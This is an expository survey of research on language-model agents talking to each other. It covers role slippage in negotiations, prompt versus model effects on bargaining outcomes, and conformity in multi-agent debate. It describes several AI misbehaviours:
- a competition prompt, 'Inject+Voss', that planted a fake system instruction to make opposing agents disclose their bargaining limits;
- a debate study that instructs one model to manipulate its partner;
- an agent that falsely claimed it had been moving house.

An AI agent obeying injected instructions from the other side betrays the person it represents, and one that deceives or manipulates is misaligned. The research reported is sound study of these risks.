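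The measured rates of echoing also depend on which model judges the conversations. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o on 91% of 150 conversations, but when four models judged the same sample, the share they marked as echoing ranged from 28% for GPT-4o to 46% for GPT-4.1. Comparisons between customer models are therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

Reasoning before each reply did little to prevent echoing. Reasoning models echoed in 32.8% of conversations and the others in 37.7%, and low, medium and high reasoning effort gave nearly identical results. Before one message that slipped out of role, Gemini 2.5 Pro's printed reasoning included "the user wants me to book a hotel room" and a plan to report back to that user. But the only other party in the conversation was the hotel, whose messages arrive in the user slot, so the model may have treated the opposing negotiator as the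 person it was serving. This is only a hint about the cause, because Shekkizhar and colleagues caution that such traces often look like justifications after the fact.

Telling the model that it represented only the customer's interests didn't stop the echoing either. Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed in the same high range under all three versions of the prompt. A stricter format worked better. The researchers required each reply to begin with a short statement of the model's role, followed by the message, and sent only the message to the partner. Echoing then fell to 9% across 24 configurations with GPT and Claude Sonnet models. They didn't test the Gemini models this way, and those had some of the highest rates, so this was not a fall from 70% to 9%.

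The format probably works because the model reminds itself of its role immediately before it writes each message. Shanahan and colleagues propose a similar remedy for twenty questions, where the model could record its object in a hidden note and keep its answers consistent with it. The position of the reminder seems to matter. Shekkizhar and colleagues had a program add identity reminders to a model's earlier messages every few turns, but one model playing a customer copied the reminder into its reply and kept talking like hotel staff.

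The first slip came at turn 7.6 on average, which the researchers take as a sign that roles weaken as conversations get longer. But conversations with echoing lasted only 9.6 turns on average, so the typical slip came near the end, when a deal is nearly or already complete and the two sides exchange confirmations and courtesies. The length may weaken the role, as in the example with the odds, or closing a sale may simply prompt customer-service language. Making the negotiation longer while keeping the same kind of ending would show which. Length can't be the only cause, because GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, which rarely slipped, did so around the third or fourth turn.

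### When debaters return to the default view

A model can drift from its assigned role towards its partner's, as when a model playing a guest starts to talk like a clerk, but it can also drift towards its own leaning. In 2024, Taubenfeld and colleagues instructed models to debate from particular political perspectives and found that the speakers tended to move towards the model's own leaning despite the prompt. That result alone might only mean that debaters in the training text become more moderate as they talk. So the researchers also trained the model further to change its leaning, and the debaters then moved towards the new one. This is the stronger evidence, because the training changed the weights but not the assigned perspectives, so the shift must come at least partly from the model. The models tested are several generations old, and newer ones may hold an assigned side better.

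A newer test from Marks and colleagues looks for the same kind of pull without a debate. They wrote the beginning of a message from a user who will flip a coin to choose between two tasks. Heads means working out the odds of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails means writing a program to poison a city's water supply. The message breaks off just before the user reports the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, with different tasks and with the sides of the coin swapped, it generally favoured whichever result led to the task the assistant prefers. The base model Anthropic trained it from usually gave each result about half the probability.

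In this test the model is writing the user's words, and a coin flip shouldn't depend on anyone's preferences, yet the assistant's preferences still affect the text. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that a trained model only predicts what the current speaker would say. Marks and colleagues offer several explanations, including that the assistant's traits carry over into every character the model writes, or that the model has learned to expect stories in which things go the assistant's way. Under either explanation, post-training still influences the text when the model writes as another speaker. The test uses a very stark contrast, between dice and mass poisoning, and doesn't measure how strong this influence would be against a detailed role over ten turns.

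Researchers have also asked models which identity they would rather have. They gave 13 models system prompts describing what the models were, such as their weights, the current conversation, or a character that persists across conversations. Each model then rated switching to the alternatives on a five-point scale. Models given one of the six full descriptions ranked their own first between 75% and 96% of the time, depending on the description. Models told only their name and that they were an AI assistant preferred to switch 84% of the time. With that minimal prompt, 11 of the 13 preferred the persistent character over all other options.

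So an assigned identity can hold quite firmly, at least when the question is about the identity itself. But the models didn't accept every description. In a companion test on a scale from −2 to 2, a self-contradictory one averaged −1.72. Models also differed in how much the prompt swayed them. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3 Max responded mainly to the description on offer, while Grok 4.1 and o3 were the most inclined to defend the identity they already had. These are stated preferences from a single exchange, and they may partly reflect how developers train models to talk about their own nature.

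### Whether the two failures have one cause

Some mirroring may be drift back to the model's default character. In all three commercial domains, the customer's side echoed more often than the seller's. Simple copying doesn't obviously explain this difference, since the seller has a partner to copy too. Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect that training is responsible, because it mostly casts models as representatives of a business who serve a human customer. That role is much closer to the hotel clerk's than the guest's, so a model that plays the guest and starts talking like the clerk may be returning to its own habits, which its partner happens to share.

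The message to Mr. Smith shows signs of both. Its opening repeats the hotel's previous message almost word for word, but the offer of further help at the end is a stock phrase of chat assistants and appears in none of the hotel's printed messages. One of the medical failures looks similar, with a patient's model starting to explain its own blood sugar readings to the doctor as "your" readings. This copies a doctor, but it is also what an assistant does when someone asks about test results.

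Customers may have echoed more than sellers simply because many of the models playing customers were worse at keeping any role. The researchers tried 22 settings as customers but only three as sellers, and they describe those three as models with low echoing rates. Putting the same models on both sides equally often would settle this.

The differences between tasks fit a common cause fairly well, namely that models return to their default behaviour. Echoing was generally lowest in the purchase of supplies, where the customer is itself a business and its role is closer to what models are trained to do. A political debate touches opinions that post-training may have shaped, so a return to the default shows up as a change of view. Few models are likely to have a default opinion on the price of a hotel room, so in a booking it would show up as a change of manner. But the tasks don't rank in the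 same order for every model. Most models echoed less as patients than as customers, while Llama 3.1 8B echoed more, at 30% as a patient and 11.5% as a customer. And since GPT-5 rarely slipped out of its role in tasks where Gemini 2.5 Flash usually did, the choice of model matters at least as much as the task or the length of the conversation.

To separate the two explanations, an experiment needs a partner whose influence would move the model's statements away from its default. Suppose a model rates a policy at 3 out of 10 when it has no role, and a role prompt moves it to 6. If its partner argues for 9, a drift down towards 3 suggests that the model is returning to its default, while a drift up towards 9 suggests that it is following its partner. A partner who argued for 1 would not separate the explanations, because the rating should fall under either one. In bargaining, the seller could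 be a curt private owner selling a bicycle, who sounds nothing like an assistant. The model playing the buyer should become curt and start defending the bicycle's price if it mirrors the seller, but should ask whether there is anything else it can help with if it returns to its default.

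## Negotiation: how much the human's instructions decide and how much the model does

A model can play a buyer faithfully throughout a negotiation and still pay too much. Researchers can use the price to measure which side gave way, because the buyer and seller want opposite things. The price could reflect the instructions or the model that carried them out. Researchers who varied the instructions found that they mattered a great deal. Anthropic varied the model in a market with real goods and found that the model mattered more than the instructions.

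### What counts as a better deal

Imas, Lee and Misra, in *Agentic Interactions*, use the sale of a 2020 Toyota Camry. The seller can trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer can get one from a dealer for $22,000. These alternatives give each side a reservation price, the point at which a deal is no better than walking away. Any price between the two leaves both sides better off, and the $4,000 between them is the surplus, the total gain from making the deal. For a price p,

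seller's gain = p − 18,000

buyer's gain = 22,000 − p

buyer's share = (22,000 − p) / 4,000

At $20,500, the seller gains $2,500 and the buyer $1,500, so the buyer's share is 37.5%. At $19,000, it is 75%. The total gain, or surplus, is $4,000 at either price, but neither side gains anything if the talks fail. An agent can therefore fail its principal, the person it negotiates for, by conceding too much of the surplus or by missing a deal that would have helped both sides.

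The car sale is a distributive negotiation, in which the two sides negotiate only the price. In an integrative negotiation, they negotiate several issues and can trade one against another. For example, a landlord who cares most about a long lease may accept a lower rent from a tenant who agrees to stay for three years, which increases their combined gain.

### One model, hundreds of prompt writers

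Imas and colleagues asked participants to write two prompts for the car sale, one for a buying agent and one for a selling agent. Everyone had the same facts and the same goal, and earned a bonus of $1 for every $1,000 of their two agents' average gain. Participants could test their prompts in simulated negotiations as often as they liked. A separate group bargained over the same car themselves, in real time. eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets* reports samples of 299 people with agents and 304 without. These figures are second-hand, and eLLMo has a stake in the claim that prompts matter because it builds simulated customers from written personas.

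Every agent ran on the same model and knew nothing about the people who had written the prompts. If the prompts made no difference, outcomes would vary only through the chance involved in generating text. Because each buyer agent met many seller agents, the researchers could separate the two prompts' effects with an equation of this kind:

buyer's share = aᵢ + bⱼ + e

Here aᵢ stands for the buyer prompt that person i wrote, bⱼ for the seller prompt that person j wrote, and e for everything else, including chance. *Agentic Interactions*, Bronevetsky's (2026) notes on a talk by Imas, reports that the individual writers account for 73% of the variation in outcomes.

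Imas and colleagues report that measured characteristics of the prompt writers explain about 17% of the variation, and that the content of the prompts, represented as numbers that encode meaning, explains 63%. These shares overlap, so they can't meaningfully be added. A person's gender or personality could affect the outcome only through the prompt that person wrote.

According to eLLMo, women did worse than men as sellers when people bargained for themselves, but selling agents instructed by women did better than those instructed by men. The abstract of *Agentic Interactions* (2026) also describes "machine fluency", the ability to get an agent to pursue one's own goal, which differs between people in partly predictable ways.

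In eLLMo, the variance of outcomes was 16.5% higher with agents than without, even though the agents shared one model. The share of deals that split the surplus evenly was about 14% instead of 35%. If the model had a strong preference for fair deals, outcomes should have moved towards an even split whatever the prompt. Any such preference was too weak to cancel the differences between the people who wrote the prompts.

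But the design cannot show what the model added. If the model had conceded an extra $300 to every buyer, all the prices would have fallen by the same amount and the writers' 73% would not have changed. Imas and colleagues also tried better models and saw little difference, but if both sides received the better model, their improvements may have cancelled out.

### Warm prompts and ruthless prompts

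A competition that MIT researchers held in February 2025 helps show which features of a prompt lead to better results. Participants wrote prompts for negotiating agents, and every agent negotiated with every other over the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports over 180,000 negotiations in total. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), an earlier analysis, covers about 120,000, with prompts from 253 participants.

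All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini. A second model, GPT-4.5, rated each prompt from 0 to 100 for how much it emphasised warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy with the other side. The researchers also scored dominance, roughly how forcefully an agent pushes its own interests, and related the two scores to each outcome Y:

Y = β₀ + β₁ · warmth + β₂ · dominance + e

The coefficient β₁ is the change in the outcome for each additional point of warmth when dominance stays the same. Warm agents reached deals more often in both distributive and integrative negotiations. In the integrative ones, they also earned more for themselves and created more value for the two sides together. But among completed deals, warm agents claimed less and dominant agents claimed more.

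A warm agent can claim less per deal and still earn more, as an invented example shows. In the car sale, a ruthless agent takes 60% of the surplus but closes only half its deals, so it gains 0.5 × $2,400 = $1,200 on average. A warm agent takes 45% but closes nine deals in ten, so it gains 0.9 × $1,800 = $1,620.

Two of the prompts that MIT Sloan describes fit this pattern. "The Art of the Deal" called for "ruthless tactics" and declared fairness irrelevant. When agents used it, their opponents routinely broke off the talks. "Therapist 2.0" put rapport above everything else but also told the agent to use what it learned to get "every drop of value" from the deal. It was good at closing deals and claiming value.

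The organisers' standard instructions told every agent that it could walk away, and each agent also followed a prompt from its own author. GPT-4o-mini was therefore not simply reacting to rude partners as it would by default, and its behaviour does not necessarily mean that it dislikes them. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, cautions in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and has to keep negotiating.

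Another strong competitor, "Inject+Voss", sent its opponents what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from the opening one to the best and final one, with a promise that the answers would stay hidden. An opponent that complied revealed its bargaining position by following a prompt from the human on the other side of the deal.

The participants chose how warm to make their prompts, so the warmer prompts may also have been better in other ways. In *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) report no new experiment but propose a research programme that would remove this problem. Researchers would assign the traits themselves, for example warmth 50 and dominance 50 out of 100, and pair every combination with every other. Vaccaro and Curhan expect agents to keep an assigned personality even against a hostile partner. Some of the guests' agents began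 to talk like hotel staff, which is a reason to check this, and the proposal includes such checks. They also warn that a step from 60 to 70 may change behaviour more or less than a step from 70 to 80, and that different models may express the same setting differently.

### Project Deal

*Project Deal* (2026) describes a market that Anthropic ran in December 2025, in which Claude models traded real belongings on behalf of 69 employees. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers shaped the system prompt for that person's agent, which had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in a workplace chat channel without consulting anyone.

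Anthropic ran four such markets in parallel with the same people. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most advanced model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants later met to exchange the goods.

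A broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and for $38 when Haiku did. Anthropic compared prices across all 782 deals in the four markets, allowing for differences between items. Opus sellers earned $2.68 more than Haiku sellers (p = 0.030), and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers (p = 0.015). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the model had no effect. These differences are considerable relative to the median price of $12, though Anthropic cautions that they may be overestimates if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes another study of consumer markets that found wide differences in skill between agents.

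The bargaining style that people asked for seemed to matter less. One participant wanted colleagues to think of the agent as nice, and another told his to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Claude read the interviews and marked which people had asked for aggressive bargaining. Those people's items were 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell (p = 0.43), and their agents paid $0.56 more when buying (p = 0.778), but neither difference was statistically significant. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining earned about $6 more per item sold, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher on average. After adjusting for asking prices, Anthropic estimates the difference at about $1 (p = 0.275).

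### Why the two studies disagree about instructions

Anthropic notes that this result is somewhat in tension with the work of Imas and colleagues. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the 73% covers everything in a prompt, from the opening offer to the advice on when to walk away, whereas Anthropic tested only the prompt's aggressiveness. Other parts of the prompt could still have a large effect.

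Project Deal also does not rule out a sizeable effect of aggressive instructions. The estimate of $0.56 and its p-value imply a 95% confidence interval from paying about $3.30 less to paying about $4.50 more. That range includes the $2.45 that buyers saved by having Opus. Aggressive instructions changed the chance of a sale by an estimated 5.2 points, close to the 6.6 points estimated for an Opus seller, and neither estimate was statistically significant. The experiment measures the effect of the model more precisely because the same person's goods could go on sale under both models, while each person gave only one set of instructions.

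Anthropic also did not assign the instructions at random, so people who asked for hard bargaining may have owned different things or valued them differently. Adjusting for asking prices only partly solves this problem. The adjustment is right if the aggressive sellers owned more expensive things. But if they asked more for similar things, the high asking price was part of their instructions, and adjusting for it removes a real effect of those instructions.

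Imas and colleagues' participants wrote and tested their own prompts, and earned more for better ones. Anthropic's participants answered Claude's interview questions for a few minutes, and the resulting system prompts may also have varied less in wording than prompts the participants wrote themselves. In Anthropic's market, several buyers could bid against each other for the same item, as happened with a lab-grown ruby, and the seller's bargaining style then has less influence on the price.

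Anthropic tested only some of these explanations. It adjusted for asking prices and argues that the agents could follow instructions, citing one that haggled as an exasperated cowboy because the person it represented had asked it to. This example shows that an instruction could control an agent's tone, but not that "negotiate hard" changed its offers. Neither study compared prompts people wrote themselves with prompts based on an interview, or gave the same seller friendly instructions in one market and aggressive ones in another. The four parallel markets would suit the second comparison well, and it would measure the effect of the instructions about as precisely as the effect of the model.

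### Nineteen ping-pong balls

One purchase in the real market illustrates the difference between what the instruction fixed and what the model chose. A participant called Mikaela told the agent to buy something as a gift for itself. The agent offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls and said its human had allowed it one thing under $5. The seller's agent, also Claude, replied that the sale felt "cosmically correct".

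| Part of the purchase | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| The decision to buy Claude a gift | Mikaela's instruction |
| The limit of $5 | Mikaela's instruction, as the agent reported it |
| The phrase "perfectly spherical orbs of possibility" | The seller's listing |
| The choice of ping-pong balls | The buyer's model |
| The offer of $3 | The buyer's model |

The idea of buying a gift came from a person, so only the choice of object could express the model's own taste. The listing also encouraged that choice by suggesting the balls for art projects, robots or "whatever weird thing you're making", and the buyer's agent called them "delightfully weird". Claude may favour odd objects, or it may have looked for something amusing because it had to play a Claude choosing a present, and taken the most playful listing it could afford.

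The same person's agent also shopped in the other three markets, which would allow a first check. If it bought the ping-pong balls each time, chance would be an unlikely explanation, but the listing might still be responsible. Swapping the descriptions would help test that. If the market offered "19 used ping-pong balls" next to a stapler with an extravagant description, both for $3, the agent's choice would show whether it was responding to the writing or the object.

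Some of what a model adds to its instructions has nothing to do with preferences. While arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, one Claude agent excused a late reply by saying it had been busy "moving into my new place". Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing a human who writes messages online.

### The same prompts for every model

To isolate the model's contribution, one can keep the prompts fixed and change the model. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, did this with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations. A seller and a buyer bargain over the quantity q and the total payment T for an order of goods. Each unit costs the seller $30 to produce, and the buyer resells it for $60. If the buyer resells everything,

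seller's profit = T − 30q

buyer's profit = 60q − T

The actual calculation accounts for uncertain demand, which the buyer knows more about than the seller. The agents take turns making offers for up to ten rounds. As with the car, the payment determines how they split the surplus.

The table gives the buyer's average share of the surplus when each company's most capable model bargained with itself and with the other two.

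| | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini 3 Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 sells | 38% | 54% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro sells | 43% | 54% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max sells | 66% | 79% | 91% |

GPT-5.2 got the smallest share as a buyer and Qwen3-Max the largest, regardless of which model was selling. Qwen3-Max also conceded the most as a seller, regardless of which model was buying. If each model is given one number for how much it concedes as a seller and another for how much it obtains as a buyer, adding the seller's number to the buyer's reproduces all nine shares to within three percentage points. Liang and Xu describe a model's bargaining advantage as relational rather than intrinsic, because GPT-5.2 got 38% when buying from itself and more when buying from other models. The result does depend on the opponent, but each model's contribution to it hardly changes from one opponent to the next,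 which is good evidence of a tendency that persists across partners.

It is less clear that the tendency is a preference. When Opus gets a better price than Haiku, the simplest explanation is that it is more skilled at pursuing its principal's goal. GPT-5.2 likewise did better than the weaker GPT-5-mini as both buyer and seller. Lack of skill could explain part of Qwen3-Max's weakness as a seller, because it also agreed to less efficient quantities in that role. But as a buyer it got more than GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro did from the same sellers, so it isn't a weak negotiator in general. Either a leaning towards buyers or a habit of treating prices close to cost as normal would explain both results. Liang and Xu do not settle on a cause.

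A model that disobeys its prompt may have miscalculated rather than followed a preference of its own. Both sides had instructions to reject any deal that would lose them money, but GPT-4o-mini made such deals in 36% of its negotiations with itself. The three flagship models never did so when playing against themselves. The MIT competition ran entirely on GPT-4o-mini, so its findings on warmth may not carry over to stronger models.

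The ranking of the three companies also stayed the same under some changes to the prompts. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, Alibaba's gave buyers the largest average share and OpenAI's the smallest, even when the agents could exchange only numbers or the prompt no longer mentioned the cost of delay. The shares themselves were less stable. For example, GPT-5-mini's buyer share rose from 42% to 51% when it could send only numerical offers.

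One setting in the prompt had a strong effect on the split. It gave each side a discount factor, the fraction of its value that a profit keeps for every further round. With a factor of 0.9, a profit of $1,000 is worth $900 one round later, and with 0.4 only $400. The side that loses less by waiting can hold out for more. In a 1982 model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, with no private information and no limit on rounds, the side that makes the first offer receives

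(1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

of the surplus, where δ₁ is its own factor and δ₂ the other side's. A factor of 0.9 against 0.4 gives it 94%. The benchmark that Liang and Xu use, which takes private information into account, gives a patient buyer about 91% and an impatient one about 13%. The models gave them 71% and 40%. They reacted in the right direction, but only about two fifths as strongly as the theory predicts. This isn't a framing effect, since a higher cost of delay is a good reason to settle for less.

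Liang and Xu attribute 90% of the explained variation in the buyer's share to these patience settings. But all the factors in that calculation together explained only 15% of the total variation, and the company behind the model was not one of them. Both this 90% and the 73% from Imas and colleagues depend on how widely the researchers varied the prompts and the models, so neither figure measures how much prompts matter in general.

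All nine models moved lopsided splits closer to even. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a related tendency when GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro traded coloured chips under instructions adapted from those for 216 human players. In one version of the game, the models achieved up to 62% of the possible gains and the humans 59%. But the models made more generous offers, which other models usually accepted, while people more often rejected each other's proposals.

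By contrast, Imas and colleagues' agents split the surplus evenly less often than people did. The prompts may explain the difference, because those participants wrote playbooks to win as much as possible, while the chip traders and the supply-chain agents had plain instructions that were the same for everyone. Plausibly, models are conciliatory by default and a determined prompt can make them less so. Running the car sale on the same model with both a plain prompt and the participants' playbooks would show how much the playbooks change its behavior.

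## Why models come to agree with each other

Models that discuss a moral dilemma or the causes of climate change often finish with the same answer, even though, unlike models bargaining over the price of a car, they don't need to agree. Persuasion by argument is only one of at least four possible causes.

Models may agree because they already held the same view before the conversation, or because one gave the other a convincing reason. A model may also conform, following its partners because there are many of them or because one has higher status. Or it may defer to whatever appears in the user slot of its chat template, where its partner's messages normally go.

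| Cause | What would identify it |
|---|---|
| Shared starting views | The models agree just as often when they answer separately |
| Persuasion by argument | Fewer answers change when a weak argument replaces a strong one from the same speaker |
| Conformity | More answers change when more speakers, or higher-ranking ones, take a position without adding an argument |
| Deference to the user's turn | Fewer answers change when the same text appears outside the user's turn |

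### How often models agree without talking

Suppose two copies of a model each choose option A 70% of the time and never see each other's answers. Both choose A in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases and both choose B in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so they agree in 58%. If each chooses A 90% of the time, they agree in 82%. For any two models and any number of options, the rate is

agreement = Σₖ pₖ qₖ

where pₖ and qₖ are the probabilities that the first and the second model choose option k. Agreement is evidence of influence only above this level. If the copies with the 70% leaning agree in 79% of their conversations, talking has removed half of the disagreements, because (0.79 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.5.

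The probabilities must be calculated separately for each question, because a model that chooses A on 70% of all questions but never varies its answer to a given question will agree with its copy every time. The easiest way to avoid the mistake of pooling the questions is to record the models' answers before they see each other's messages.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had pairs of models judge 1,000 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. For each dispute, the models chose one of five verdicts on who was at fault. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed on 66% of the disputes before any exchange and on 91% after up to four rounds, so most of the final agreement was there from the start. Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed with each of the other two on about 53% at first and on 83% to 89% at the end.

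A model might change some verdicts simply because it considers the dispute a second time, so the partner may not account for all of the increase. Asking each model to answer again without showing it the other's verdict would measure this effect.

### When a shared view returns during the debate

Agreement can also look like persuasion if one model was instructed to take its starting position. In *To Manipulate or Not*, Siahkamari, Nguyen and MacNeil (2026) ran 480 debates of 20 rounds each on whether climate change is caused mainly by human activity or natural processes. They used GPT-6 Luna and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in all four ordered pairings. One model in each debate had no assigned stance, and the other had to argue for human causes, natural causes or a neutral position. Both rated their views in separate calls before, during and after the debate. On the scale below, 0 is the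 strongest support for natural causes and 6 the strongest support for human causes.

| Without a stance | With a stance | Change in the model without a stance | Change in the model with a stance | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | Luna | −0.11 | +1.23 | 1.47 | 0.21 |
| Gemini | Gemini | −0.63 | +0.07 | 1.85 | 1.60 |
| Luna | Gemini | +0.03 | −0.79 | 2.20 | 3.03 |
| Gemini | Luna | −0.93 | +1.16 | 1.63 | 2.33 |

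The two copies of Luna almost closed the gap between them. The two copies of Gemini narrowed theirs a little, though the confidence interval includes zero. When the two models in a conversation were different, they moved apart on average.

Nearly all the convergence between the two Luna copies came from the one with an assigned stance. Luna starts at 5.91 when it has no assigned stance, so this copy was moving towards Luna's default view. Its partner argued for that view, so persuasion could also explain the change. But Luna with an assigned stance moved almost as far when it debated Gemini, which started lower, at 4.72, and on average drifted towards natural causes during the debate. That makes it more likely that Luna was returning to its default view, as the debaters did in Taubenfeld and colleagues' political debates.

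These explanations are hard to tell apart when the topic is climate change, because Luna's default view is also the mainstream scientific one. A model that returned to its default and a model that gave more weight to the evidence would both move towards 6. A better test would be a question of taste or value on which the two models started with opposite leanings.

The debates also show how little friendly replies reveal about a model's position. At every turn after the opening message, the models had to accept, reject or ignore what their partner had said. Those without a stance accepted 90% of the time and those with one 87%, but the average gap across all debates was 1.79 both before and after. (Models may also answer differently when their partner can't see the answer, which is a separate test of sincerity.)

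In half of the debates, the model with the stance was also told to manipulate and persuade its partner. The gap narrowed by an average of 0.21 points with this instruction and widened by 0.23 without it. The difference of 0.44 could be due to chance (p = 0.063), and none of the four pairings showed a clear effect on its own. A narrower gap wouldn't prove that the manipulation worked, because the gap also shrinks when the manipulator gives in. The instruction didn't suggest any tactics, so a more specific prompt might have more effect.

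### Who answers first

In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's first format, two models gave their verdicts at the same time and then read each other's explanations. GPT-4.1 rarely revised its first verdict, doing so in 3.1% of the disputes it discussed with Claude and 0.6% of those it discussed with Gemini. Claude and Gemini revised theirs in 28% to 41%.

In the second format, the models answered in turn, so the second had already read the first one's verdict and explanation. When Claude answered first, the two models agreed in the first round in almost 90% of the disputes, which is about 70% fewer disagreements than at the baseline of 66% agreement. When GPT-4.1 answered first, they agreed in the first round in only about 40%. This is below the baseline, so Claude seems to have disagreed with GPT-4.1 more often after reading its verdict than without reading it.

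Claude's arguments alone can't explain why GPT-4.1 came to agree with Claude. GPT-4.1 received Claude's explanations in both formats, but its agreement depended on whether it had already given its own verdict. Once it had, the explanations rarely changed that verdict.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen separate the two tendencies with a statistical model. Slightly simplified, the score of a verdict v for model m is

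score(v) = leaning of m + effect of the dispute + α · s + γ · n

where s is 1 if m gave verdict v in the previous round and 0 otherwise, and n is the number of earlier speakers in the current round who chose v. (The full version has another term for verdicts from previous rounds.) The coefficient α measures inertia and γ measures conformity. Raising e to the power of a coefficient gives the factor by which it multiplies the odds.

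If one earlier speaker chose a verdict, the odds that GPT-4.1 chooses it too are multiplied by 9.2, which would raise a 50% chance to 90%. If GPT-4.1 chose the verdict in the previous round, the odds are multiplied by 8.3. Gemini's factors are 5.2 for an earlier speaker and 2.8 for its own previous verdict, and Claude's are 1.0 and 4.4. DeepSeek-V3.2 was as resistant to changing its verdict as GPT-4.1 but did not follow earlier speakers. The conversation's designer can therefore make GPT-4.1 look stubborn or compliant by choosing the format, but models respond differently to the same format, and that difference comes from the models.

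The differences between the models also persisted when the system prompt changed. The default prompt instructed the models to find the correct verdict and not to change it merely for consensus. When a new version gave consensus and correctness equal weight, all three models revised more verdicts, but GPT-4.1 was still the least flexible. Consensus did not become more common. Two models that change their verdicts at the same time may swap positions, so the agreement rate can stay the same even when they strongly influence each other.

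Another model also listed the values behind each explanation, such as personal autonomy or empathy. In debates that started with a disagreement and ended in consensus, the overlap between the two lists rose by 30% to 60%, compared with 6% to 17% where the disagreement lasted. Persuasion could explain the larger rise, but a model that changed its verdict for any other reason could also have used its partner's reasons to justify the new one.

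### Six speakers with the same answer

Researchers can test conformity by having several speakers give the same answer with little argument for it. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) gave models 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions, first alone and then after six scripted participants had all given the same answer. When the six were wrong, GPT-4o missed 24% of the questions it had answered correctly alone, and Llama 3.1 405B missed 10%. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between attempts at the same question.

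The six participants had more influence if they had been right in earlier rounds, even though nobody told the model so. In that case, GPT-4o lost 38% of its correct answers and Llama 3.1 405B lost 15%. A longer shared history increased the effect, with Llama 3 70B losing 34% after one earlier round and 44% after five.

In the reverse arrangement, the six gave wrong answers at first and the right one at the end. Llama 3 70B then failed 70% of the questions it could answer alone. Weng and colleagues also count this as conformity, but distrust describes it better because the model was moving away from the group. When only three of the six gave the right answer at the end, the failure rate fell to 33%.

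The evidence that numbers matter is less clear when the group is wrong. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments, a single dissenter made people conform much less. With Qwen2 72B, a single dissenter instead raised the share of correct answers the model abandoned from about 30% to 40%. All these models date from 2024 or earlier. Larger models in the same family were generally better at keeping their correct answers, so current models may resist the group more.

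Weng and colleagues then asked two of the models to explain the answers that changed in the presence of the group. Llama 3 70B's explanations acknowledged the others' influence in 160 of 254 cases, but Qwen2 72B's did so in only 7 of 260. A model's explanation is therefore a poor guide to whether it conformed.

This is a problem for *MAEBE* (Erisken, Gothard and colleagues, 2025), which measured peer pressure from such explanations. Groups of six models rated 90 moral statements on a scale from 1 to 7, speaking in turn for four rounds and adding one sentence of reasoning each time. Another model classified these sentences and found peer pressure in 62.8% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's relevant responses, 42.7% of Llama 3.1 8B's, 24.8% of GPT-4o-mini's and 0.2% of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's. Claude may have conformed far more than Gemini, or it may just have mentioned the other speakers more readily.

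The prompt also encouraged agreement by telling the models to consider the other responses and allowing them to adopt a stronger rationale. Erisken and colleagues chose it because it led most groups to a single answer. But they gave the same prompt to models that answered alone, so its wording does not explain why groups often gave more extreme ratings than single models. Averaging the models' starting views can't explain it either, because an average can't lie outside the range of those views, so the models must have influenced each other in some way.

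In a second arrangement, a supervisor model spoke to each of the others separately and passed on what the group had said. One printed discussion is about whether people in a survival situation have a duty to share food equally with a stranger. Five of the six models give a 4, the neutral rating, in the first round. Llama opens the second round with a 5 and argues that a community needs some altruism to survive. The supervisor passes this argument to the next model and calls it a consensus, although only Llama has spoken in that round. All the other models then answer 5 too. The argument or the word "consensus" may have convinced them, but we can't tell which from the transcript.

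A supervisor told to talk the models out of their first answers raised the share of peer-pressure explanations from 28.5% to 43.9%. The classifier almost never found flattery of the supervisor (0.3%). This doesn't rule out deference to status, because the supervisor controlled what each model knew about the others and so could exert pressure in the group's name.

### The same argument in the user's turn

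Post-training teaches models to help the user, so they may give extra weight to anything in the user's turn. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) tested how much this position matters. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions and explained their reasoning. For each test question, the researchers chose an explanation from another model that had reached a different answer. In one condition, they sent this explanation in a follow-up message and asked the first model to assess it and give a final answer. In the other, they showed the model both answers together in a new prompt and asked it to choose the more accurate one.

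| Model | Adopted the other answer after a follow-up | Adopted it when both appeared together |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86% | 57% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65% | 41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37% | 32% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 46% |

Seven of the eight models adopted the other answer more often after a follow-up, though the overall difference was not statistically significant for all of them. GPT-4o-mini adopted it less often. Deference to the user's turn therefore depends heavily on the model, and newer models may behave differently.

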